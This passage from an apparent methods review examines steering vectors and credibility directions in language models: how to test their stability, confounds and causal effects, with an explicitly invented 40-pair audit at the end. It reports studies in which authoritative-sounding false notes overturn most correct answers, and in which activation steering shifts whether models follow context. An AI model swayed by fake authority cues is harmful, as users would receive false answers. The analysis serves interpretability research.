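In the first section's made-up example, the credible sentences scored 8.0 and 7.8 on the direction and the unreliable ones 2.2 and 3.6. The averages are 7.9 and 2.9 and the variances are 0.01 and 0.49, so d′ is 5/0.5 = 10.

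That value is far too high because it was measured on the same two pairs that produced the direction. With 30 pairs of pure noise, spread evenly over 50 dimensions, d′ would still be about 1.8 if topics added no variation of their own. Holding out each topic in turn, as in the previous section, avoids this.

Directional agreement can stay high while d′ falls. This happens when topics shift both sides of a pair up or down together, because the shifts cancel in the difference vectors but widen the spread of the scores.

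Across the 36 behaviours, steering worked better when either measure was higher, and the rank correlations with the average effect, the anti-steerable share and the ranking by slope were all statistically significant. With 36 behaviours, a correlation of only about 0.33 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so a measure can correlate significantly with steering and still predict it imprecisely. Braun also cautions that the measures may not cause good steering, since both could result from the model having one coherent direction for the behaviour.

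Directional agreement is also a poor guide for choosing between prompt formats. When Braun put an instruction before each question and left out the answer letter, the directions settled much faster, with cosines above 0.95 from ten pairs for most behaviours, but steering did not become more reliable. This is probably because every pair for a behaviour used the same two instructions, and the difference between them makes all the difference vectors alike, whether or not it affects the answer. A dataset of credibility pairs that always contrasts the same journal with the same magazine would show high agreement for a similar reason.

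### Does separation predict steering after all?

Bas and Novak report that separation did not predict success across their 50 behaviours. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was −0.045 and the rank correlation −0.122. The 95 per cent interval for the first runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relationship in their data is unlikely. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
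|---|---|---|
| Separation | Gap between the two sides, divided by their spread | Gap between the two sides, not divided by their spread |
| Success | Change from the unsteered model | Final score for the behaviour |
| Outputs | Multiple-choice answers | Free text scored by a judge model |
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |

The two gaps may not both concern activations. Bas and Novak describe theirs in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the behaviour. If they mean the second, their result isn't evidence about the geometry of the activations.

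Leaving out the spread matters on either reading. The same gap of 5 gives a d′ of 10 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 if it is 5.

Measuring success by the final score could also hide a relationship between the activation gap and the effect of steering. If steering raises agreeableness from 80 to 85 and deception from 10 to 60, agreeableness has the higher final score even though steering changed deception far more. A larger activation gap also produces a longer vector. If the vectors kept their original lengths, the same coefficient pushed the behaviours with large gaps further, possibly past the point where stronger steering weakens the behaviour.

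The two results are therefore compatible. Bas and Novak give good reason not to forecast with the raw gap, and their free-text test is closer to how people use steering. Braun's evidence for d′ comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. Computing d′ for the 50 behaviours and comparing it with the change from the unsteered score would show whether his finding extends to free text.

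### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if a credibility vector passes the test and beats every control, this doesn't show that the model represents credibility along that vector, because infinitely many other vectors would have produced the same behaviour.

Their argument starts from an approximation. For a small enough vector v and strength α, the change in the logits is about αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

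J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that J maps it to zero, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a vector that points in a different direction but has the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the logits change smoothly with the activations, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the property, and that steering can change the output at all. They also assume that J has a nontrivial null space, which is harder to defend. J has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so it may map no nonzero vector exactly to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt at once, and the proof does not establish that such a vector exists.

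As support, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and along 116 to 139 of 2,048 in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. If each prompt supplied one activation, the 200 activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions in any model. They also acknowledge that measuring where activations vary does not show which directions the later layers ignore.

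Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector on 100 inputs and measures the logit difference for each. If the vector is small, each logit difference changes in proportion to the dot product of the vector with that input's gradient, which is the direction that raises the logit difference fastest. To this approximation, she could add any vector at right angles to all 100 gradients and get the same results. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, such vectors span at least 3,996 dimensions.

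### The experiment on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in the same two models. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs and altered it by adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1. They then steered the models with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts, and classifiers scored the outputs for the trait. They compared the results using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

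With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores with no true difference would give a d of about 0.11 by chance, so adding the random vectors had little or no detectable effect. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the original vector. If that length was 10, adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it gives a vector with a cosine of 0.995 to the original, so we would expect the same result. The random vector also doesn't necessarily lie in the null space just because it is at right angles to the original.

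A further test added random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far the logits moved. They moved 85 to 105 per cent as far as with the steering vector in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama, so the random vectors are clearly not in the null space. In Qwen, adding a random vector moved the logits only about 0.7 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise this difference, but replacement removes one vector and adds another, so a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, would be expected if the model were equally sensitive in every direction.

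They also compared the difference in means with the first principal component. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. These results are strong evidence for their claim only if the vectors have a substantial effect, because two vectors that both do very little will also give similar scores. Ruling that out requires comparing each vector's effect with no steering.

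The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the modest version of the argument, which needs no experiment. Braun's prompt formats are a clearer practical example, because some of them produced directions that were nearly at right angles but had similar average effects. So a successful steering test doesn't show that the extracted direction is the only one that would work.

### Ways to narrow the choice

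The argument is about what steering can show, and researchers can use other evidence too. A set of contrastive pairs has exactly one difference in means, so the extraction itself is unambiguous. When several explanations fit the steering results equally well, checking for confounds and testing on new wordings can rule some of them out.

Another reply is to add constraints to identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention three: the underlying properties are statistically independent, the vector uses only a few features, or the vector works the same way across environments. They did not test whether any of these recovers a unique direction. A constraint also helps only if it is true of the model. Requiring few features would select the wrong vector if the model represents credibility with many features.

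Researchers can also make the test more demanding by adding inputs and kinds of output, since each addition rules out some of the alternatives. In many cases, the effects of the vectors from Braun's formats correlated above 0.8 across behaviours, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed. The vector from worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to help most where they helped least. Comparing effects on individual inputs can therefore distinguish vectors that look interchangeable on average. It also helps to measure behaviours that should not change. Cross-Rule Transfer did this and showed that a vector had only appeared to repair a model's reasoning.

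Venkatesh and Kurapath compared their original and altered vectors on new topics and genres, and found mostly small differences. The largest, with an effect size (d) of about 0.7, were for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. They attribute these differences to classifier scores varying more for such complex traits. But noisier scores increase the standard deviation that d divides by, which should make d smaller. At face value, the two vectors were not equivalent for these traits on familiar prompts.

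### What a failed test can mean

If adding the credibility vector doesn't make the model more likely to accept a claim, the researcher can check whether the source affects the model's answer without steering. This means attributing the same claims to a botany journal and to a gossip magazine, then comparing the logit differences. If they are the same, the model may represent credibility but not use it for this question, perhaps because it answers from what it already knows about grass. In that case, we shouldn't expect any credibility vector to change the answer by imitating a better source.

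If changing the source shifts the logit difference by, say, 2 logits, the model responds to something about the source, and steering may have failed because of the layer or token position. By a late layer, the model may have finished using the source, which is how Padia explained the failures at later layers in Steering Arena. In an early layer, the model may not yet have computed how credible the source is. Adding the vector only at the last token can also fail if later layers read information about the source from earlier tokens. Swapping activations between the two versions of the text can locate the layers and positions that matter, without relying on the extracted direction.

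When such an exchange changes the answer at some layer but steering with the vector at the same place doesn't, the problem is most likely the direction itself. Low split-half agreement suggests noise, which more pairs can reduce. If agreement is high, a shared confound may make up most of the vector. The model may also represent different kinds of source separately, which the researcher can test by extracting a direction for each kind and steering with it.

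## Credibility pairs, checked from start to finish

A text can make a source look more credible in several ways, and most natural pairs change more than one at once. In the table, the hedging contrast comes from Shih and colleagues, and the authority and endorsement contrasts come from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026). The other three contrasts are invented.

| Intended difference | More credible | Less credible | What else differs |
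|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn. | I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is Saturn. | Hedging, and who is speaking |
| Hedging | The grass is definitely purple. | There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple. | Length, and whether the text mentions where the claim comes from |
| Consensus | Geologists agree that the cave floods. | A geologist claims that the cave floods. | "Claims" hints at doubt |
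| Cited evidence | Measurements at 40 wells show that the lake is shrinking. | People say that the lake is shrinking. | Length, and the presence of a number |
| Length and detail | The harbour master, who has kept the tide log since 2009, says the ferry leaves at six. | The harbour master says the ferry leaves at six. | Evidence of expertise |
| Presence of an endorsement | According to the verified source, the answer is Saturn. | No note at all | Length, and whether anything in the prompt favours Saturn |

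The last contrast is easy to mistake for the first. A direction extracted from it could represent only that somebody has proposed an answer, whether or not that person is reliable.

### The colour task

Shih and colleagues combine most of the checks described so far in one study. They give a model a context that names the wrong colour for something with an obvious colour, such as purple for grass. The prompt ends in "The grass is", and they compare the model's logits for twelve colours. The highest logit shows whether the model followed the context ("purple") or its memory ("green"). Qwen2.5-7B followed the context on 90 per cent of the high-authority prompts and 14 per cent of the low-authority ones.

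The directions come from different prompts, in which the context agrees with the model's memory. The context says grass is green on both sides of each pair, and the authority of the claim changes. On the conflict prompts, the model is usually about to answer "purple" on the high-authority side and "green" on the low-authority side, so the difference vectors would also contain the upcoming answer, which is a serious confound. With agreement prompts, the answer is the same on both sides and mostly cancels. The design doesn't remove differences in length or hedging.

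They used 200 agreement pairs about 36 subjects and read the activations at the final prompt token. They then steered the model at layer 21 on conflict prompts. Adding four times the average difference to low-authority prompts raised context-following from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting three times the average difference from high-authority prompts lowered it from 0.90 to 0.06. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect.

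A direction that simply favoured purple could produce some of these results, so they also checked all twelve logits. On 76 per cent of examples, the colour named in the context gained the most. This supports the claim that the direction favours whichever answer the context gives.

To test stability, Shih and colleagues extracted the direction at layer 20 from ten random halves of the subjects. The average cosine between these directions was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.93. Any two of these halves share about half their subjects, and correcting for this overlap gives an average cosine of about 0.92 for halves with no subjects in common. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the direction from all 36 subjects would then have a cosine of about 0.98 with the direction from an unlimited number of subjects.

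If we treat each subject's average as one difference vector, an agreement of 0.92 between sets of 18 implies a ρ of about 0.39. Around 15 subjects would then be enough for a cosine of 0.95 with the limit. But the halves differed only in their subjects, so we can infer little from this about the direction that other wordings would give.

### Five ways to signal authority

Shih and colleagues tested wording separately by extracting a direction from each of five families of cues: authority wording, source credibility, cited evidence, consensus and first-person confidence. In both Qwen and Llama, the directions from the first four families increased context-following on the other families that affected the model, and did so much more than a random direction.

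This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on words such as "definitely" and "rumor". It is weaker evidence that the shared component is authority, because all four families could share a broader property, such as how strongly the text recommends the claim. The families also all use the same questions about colours.

The fifth family contrasts "I might be wrong" with "I am certain". In Qwen, swapping one phrase for the other changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.01, and the direction extracted from this pair had little effect on prompts from any family. Directions from the other families still worked on these prompts. The other directions therefore don't seem to have first-person hedging in common, although one pair of phrases is a narrow test of that.

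### Exchanging activation values

Steering with four times the natural difference can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces. Shih and colleagues therefore also exchange values between matched prompts. They score both activations on the direction s, giving z_H for the high-authority prompt and z_L for the low-authority one, and then replace one score with the other:

h′ = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s

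The exchange leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged. In the first section's made-up example, the direction was (0.8, 0.6, 0), the credible grass sentence scored 8.0 and the rumour scored 2.2. The exchange adds 5.8 times the direction to the rumour's activation, which moves it from (2, 1, 1) to (6.64, 4.48, 1). It now scores 8.0, and its third number is unchanged.

They make the exchange both ways, at eight layers in a single run, because exchanging at one layer had a smaller effect. If p_H and p_L are the original rates of context-following, and p_H← and p_L← are the rates after each prompt receives the other's values, the share of the gap closed is

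[(p_L← − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←)] / (p_H − p_L)

This measure adds up two effects. At 100 per cent, the two kinds of prompt would end up with the same rate, and at 200 per cent they would have traded places. With the original rates of 0.14 and 0.90, closing 68 per cent of the gap could mean new rates of 0.40 and 0.64. So a single exchange reproduces only half the stated share on average:

| Model | Gap closed | 95 per cent interval | Average effect of one exchange, as a share of the gap |
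|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61 to 75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48 to 64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25 to 37% | 15% |

Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. Since activations hardly vary along most random directions, Shih and colleagues also tested directions along which the model's activations do vary, after removing the authority direction from them. In a more detailed analysis of Qwen, one exchange along the authority direction had an average effect of 35 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the strongest of these controls.

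Another control used random directions drawn mainly from the axes along which activations vary most. The authority direction had 7 times the effect of the strongest of these random directions in Qwen but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that this particular direction matters is therefore strong only for Qwen.

The tests above reuse the 36 subjects that produced the direction. That seems to have mattered little, because the average effect of one exchange was still 33 per cent on 24 new subjects.

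On the same new subjects, they also swapped values along two, three and four directions at each layer, taking the extra ones from conflict prompts. The average effect rose to 69, 76 and 84 per cent. These figures don't show that the directions almost fully explain how authority works, because when they shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the directions, the two-dimensional version did at least as well as the real one in all 99 attempts, and the four-dimensional version did so in 66 of 99.

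A likely reason is that conflict prompts also differ in the answer the model is about to give. Swapping more of the activation probably copies more of that answer, whatever labels the researcher used. The added dimensions affect behaviour on new subjects, but this evidence does not show that they represent authority.

### Other tasks

Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of, with twelve materials as possible answers. They extracted a direction from 48 objects and tested on 84 others. This table gives the share of the gap closed in Qwen2.5-7B, always using activation values from the task they were testing:

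| Direction extracted from | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
| Materials | 21% | 57% |

The strongest control closed 4 per cent of the gap on materials, and the interval for the difference between it and the colour direction starts at zero. The material direction did somewhat better on colours, beating the strongest control by 20 percentage points.

Noise is unlikely to explain the weak result on materials, since the colour direction was very stable. The two tasks probably have rather different limit directions. However, the prompts behind the two directions also differed in other ways, so Shih and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the task.

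They then kept the material direction and inserted values measured on colour prompts. This closed 68 per cent of the gap, against 8 per cent when they broke the link between the values and authority. But each inserted value is a single number per layer, and inserting the average for high- or low-authority colour prompts worked about as well, at 70 per cent, so the result does not show that authority transferred.

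The values also worked without rescaling, which suggests that high and low authority have similar scores on the two directions. Unrelated directions could also have similar scores, so this is not evidence that the two directions resemble each other.

The near-perfect separation mentioned in the first section comes from a third experiment, on facts about states and countries. A direction extracted from either kind of fact separated high from low authority on the other kind with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Exchanging values along the same direction, tried at all 28 layers, changed context-following by at most 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states, whereas changing the authority itself changed it by 0.454 on countries and 0.492 on states.

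Despite this result, authority directions for states and countries may have an effect, because Shih and colleagues exchanged values at only one layer at a time. Even on the colour task, exchanging values at one layer had a smaller effect than exchanging them at eight.

They also added redundant text to these prompts, such as statements identifying each entity with itself. The effect of authority on the model's answers fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states, but by their measure the activations kept about 90 per cent of the authority signal. A researcher who only read the activations would have missed that authority had mostly stopped affecting the answers.

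### Authority or the presence of an endorsement

Kumar and Chopra studied larger open-weight models, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and three closed ones. They put each trivia question in three forms:

- The neutral form has no note.
- The correct form has a note in which a verified source gives the right answer.
- The wrong form has the same note with a wrong answer.

In seven of the eight models, the wrong note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of the answers the model had got right without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, at 0.6 per cent.

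For the open-weight models, they extracted an authority direction by scaling this sum to length one, where μ_N, μ_C and μ_W are the average activations for the three forms:

(μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)

Using both kinds of note prevents the direction from representing whether the endorsed answer is true, because that difference has opposite signs in the two brackets. But both brackets also compare a prompt with a note to one without. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the contrast includes adding an endorsement as well as changing its authority.

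The endorsement may make up most of the vector. They also extracted a source direction from wrong notes and a user direction from prompts in which the user proposes the same wrong answer, subtracting the neutral form each time. The cosines between the two were 0.90 to 0.995. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a unique part, with the two unique parts equally long and all the parts at right angles. The unique part then accounts for 10% of a direction's squared length at a cosine of 0.90, and 0.5% at 0.995.

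Even so, removing the two directions had different effects. The table gives the change in how often the models accepted the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Source prompts, source direction removed | Source prompts, user direction removed | User prompts, source direction removed | User prompts, user direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −70 | −11 | −17 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −78 | −9 | +8 | −16 |
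| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64 | 0 | −37 | −34 |

The GPT-OSS result is surprising because its two directions have a cosine of 0.995. The sine of the angle between them is about 0.1, so removing one instead of the other can change the resulting activation by at most about a tenth of the original activation's length. That must have been enough to change many answers. So two credibility directions with a high cosine aren't necessarily interchangeable in an intervention. The separation worked less well in OLMo-3.1, where both directions reduced agreement with the user by similar amounts.

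Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Adding a direction extracted with shuffled labels left the answers at their usual rate. A direction extracted from plain factual notes of the same length overturned at most 2.9 per cent of them, so the effect doesn't come from extra text alone. But the plain notes apparently left out both the wrong answer and the claim of authority, so this control can't show whether the effect comes from the authority or from the endorsement of the answer.

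A better contrast has an endorsement on both sides. Kumar and Chopra measured behaviour with such wordings, which ranged from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X". All five open-weight models accepted the wrong answer least often after the hedged wording and most often after the verified one. A direction extracted from these two wordings would not reflect whether an endorsement was present, but it would still reflect the hedge "might be".

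They also built a direction from the difference between source and user cues, after removing the part the cues share. In one version, the same quoted claim follows either "The speaker is a verified expert source" or "The speaker is the user". Shifting activations from source towards user closed 55 to 61 per cent of the difference between the two cues' effects in three models. This supports the claim that attribution matters when the endorsement stays fixed, but the attribution combines expertise, verification and the speaker's identity.

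Their method failed on Gemma-4. The model's authority direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with a direction for whether the prompt had any source note, and scores along it rose with the strength of the cue. But adding it to neutral prompts overturned 10.6 per cent of answers in one run and 1.7 per cent in a repeat. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the direction tracks the presence of an endorsement without controlling whether the model accepts it. However, a linear classifier barely separated prompts with and without a note at the chosen position, which fits poorly with that explanation.

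### Crossing the source with the evidence

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) varies the news source independently of article quality. Liao and Cao showed screenshots of news articles to models that process images and text, and asked whether each article came from a credible, trustworthy news source. Eight outlets, from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*, each carried two versions of six articles. One version cited named people and public records. The other gave the same facts in sensational language with anonymous sources, and was within 8 per cent of the first version's length.

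These are the average logits for "Yes" minus those for "No" in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| High-credibility outlet | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| Low-credibility outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet changes the answer by 5.83 logits, averaged over both versions, and the sourcing changes it by 3.25, averaged over both kinds of outlet. The outlet's effect is therefore 1.79 times as large. The sourcing matters about equally for both kinds of outlet (3.29 and 3.21 logits), so the two effects are roughly additive. As in the earlier two-by-two design, a researcher could use these four groups to extract separate directions for the outlet and the sourcing.

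Liao and Cao conclude that the source overrides the evidence. But their question is about the news source, so it is reasonable for the outlet to dominate the answer. When they told the model to weigh only the evidence, the ratio fell from 1.79 to 0.05. When asked separately whether the article cited specific sources, the model relied almost entirely on the text. A researcher studying credibility has to decide whether she means the publisher's reputation or the support for the claim, because this model can respond to either.

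The question may also explain why other signs of authority hardly mattered. In each of the seven models tested, naming an expert in the article instead of an anonymous source had at most 16 per cent of the effect of the article's evidence.

Their classifier for high- and low-credibility outlets was perfect at every layer, including the first. They treat this as a warning that it may have learned the outlets' names, and show that classifiers could also partly learn arbitrary labels for the same outlets. But accuracy stayed perfect when they left out one outlet at a time, which memorised names can't explain.

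Page layout could explain it, because all four high-credibility outlets appeared on a broadsheet layout and all four low-credibility ones on a tabloid layout. Without a masthead, the two layouts differed by about 1 logit, so layout probably accounts for only a small part of the outlet effect on the model's answers. But a classifier could still use layout to separate the two groups, since any visible difference is enough, however small its effect on the answer.

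Liao and Cao also steered the model, but with a sparse autoencoder feature rather than a difference in means. Adding the feature to screenshots from high-credibility outlets reduced the gap between the outlets by 41 per cent. This supports the claim that the model uses something related to the outlet's reputation, but it doesn't measure how well a contrastive direction would work.

### Swapping the order of two documents

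When a prompt contains both sources, their order is another possible confound. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model two documents with incompatible answers to the same question. The original benchmark puts the original answer in the first document and the conflicting answer in the second. A direction for choosing the second document could therefore be a direction for giving a false answer.

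They ran the questions in both orders and extracted a direction from 235 answers by subtracting the average activation for one document choice from the average for the other. The direction separated the choices with an AUROC of 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 with the order swapped. On balanced test questions, the model chose the second document 51.5 per cent of the time. Steering one way raised this to 74.7 per cent and the other way lowered it to 32.2 per cent, while steering with a random direction left it between 51.0 and 52.3 per cent.

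The swap makes it very unlikely that the direction represents truth, but it is harder to rule out that it represents position. Assefa and Cho write that the sign follows the chosen document rather than its original position. But in an appendix, they describe a closely related readout, built from individual neurons, as depending on position. Its average is positive for answers from the second position in both orders and negative for answers from the first.

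For a credibility dataset, the remedy is to put the journal first in half the prompts and label each answer by the credibility of the chosen source. A direction that represents only position would then perform at chance.

### An audit of 40 invented pairs

The following dataset and all its results are invented. A researcher writes four pairs on each of 10 topics, for 40 pairs in total. Each pair attributes the same claim once to a credible source and once to an unreliable one. She chooses the layer in advance and reads the activation at the last token of the claim, which is the same in both versions.

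**Inspecting the pairs.** Both sides contain an endorsement, so the presence of one can't be part of the direction. But the unreliable side is longer in 34 of the 40 pairs. At this stage, she can say what the pairs contrast and that length is a likely confound, but nothing yet about the direction itself.

**Splitting by topic.** She puts five topics in each half, and the average cosine between the two directions is 0.70. Correcting for the size of the halves gives a cosine of about 0.82 between directions from two full ten-topic datasets, and about 0.91 between one of those directions and the limit direction. She can claim that ten other topics, with pairs written in the same way, would give a similar direction. By the same formulas, using 20 topics would raise the cosine with the limit direction to about 0.95.

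**Testing on held-out pairs.** She writes one pair on each of 10 new topics, and the direction ranks all 10 correctly. The lower limit for its true accuracy is 0.69, so she can claim that it ranks pairs of this kind much better than chance. The unreliable side is again usually longer, so length alone could have produced this score.

She estimates a text-length direction from separate texts, with credible and unreliable sources equally common among the long and the short ones. Its cosine with her direction is 0.5, so text length accounts for a quarter of her direction's squared norm. Noise accounts for another 18 per cent, because the squared cosine with the limit is 0.82. That leaves at most 57 per cent for credibility and any confounds she hasn't measured. If the credibility direction is at right angles to the text-length direction, its cosine with her direction is at most 0.76.

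The limit direction contains no noise, so its cosine with the length direction is higher, at about 0.5/0.91 = 0.55. Length therefore accounts for about 30 per cent of the limit direction's squared norm.

She checks the estimate on 10 more pairs, reversing the length difference so that the credible side is now longer by the same amount. The direction ranks 9 of them correctly, but the average gap falls from 4.0 to 1.6. Half of that drop is 1.2, so length produced 1.2 of the original 4.0 points, or 30 per cent, which matches the estimate from the cosine. She may claim that the direction contains something besides length that separates credible from unreliable sources, but she should not call it a credibility direction.

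**Removing length.** She projects the length direction out of every difference vector and splits the topics again. The agreement between the halves falls from 0.70 to 0.62, because both had shared the length component. The full direction's cosine with its new limit is about 0.87, slightly lower than before, but its highest possible cosine with credibility has risen from 0.76 to 0.87. She can now claim that length, as she measured it, no longer contributes to the direction, although hedging and the fame of the sources still could.

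**Steering.** She adds the corrected vector on 50 new prompts. The logit difference in favour of accepting the claim rises by 1.2 on average, compared with 0.3 for the strongest of 19 control vectors of the same length. It falls on 10 of the 50 prompts, so the anti-steerable share is 20 per cent (95 per cent interval: 10 to 34 per cent). She can claim that the vector makes the model more likely to accept claims on average, but not that it does so on every prompt.

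Replacing the unreliable source with the credible one in the text changes the logit difference by 2.0. Exchanging only the values along the direction changes it by 0.5, averaged over both ways of making the exchange, and the strongest matched control changes it by 0.1. She can claim that the component along this direction contributes about a quarter of the source's effect on these prompts, but only for the one model and one kind of task she tested.

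| Check | Invented result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the pairs | An endorsement on both sides; unreliable side longer in 34 of 40 | The pairs contrast two kinds of source, and probably length |
| Agreement between halves, split by topic | 0.70, or about 0.82 for full datasets and 0.91 with the limit | Similar pairs on other topics would give a similar direction |
| Held-out pairs on new topics | 10 of 10, lower limit 0.69 | The direction ranks similar pairs better than chance |
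| Cosine with a length direction | 0.5, a quarter of the squared length | The direction is partly a length direction |
| Pairs with the credible side longer | 9 of 10, with the gap down from 4.0 to 1.6 | Something besides length also separates the sources |
| Agreement after removing length | 0.62, or about 0.87 with the new limit | The remaining direction is fairly stable and no longer contains the measured length component |
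| Steering on 50 new prompts | 1.2 logits on average, 0.3 for the strongest control, 20% moved the wrong way | Adding the vector increases acceptance on average, but not on every prompt |
| Exchange of activation values | 0.5 of 2.0 logits, 0.1 for the strongest control | The component along the direction contributes about a quarter of the source's effect on this task in this model |
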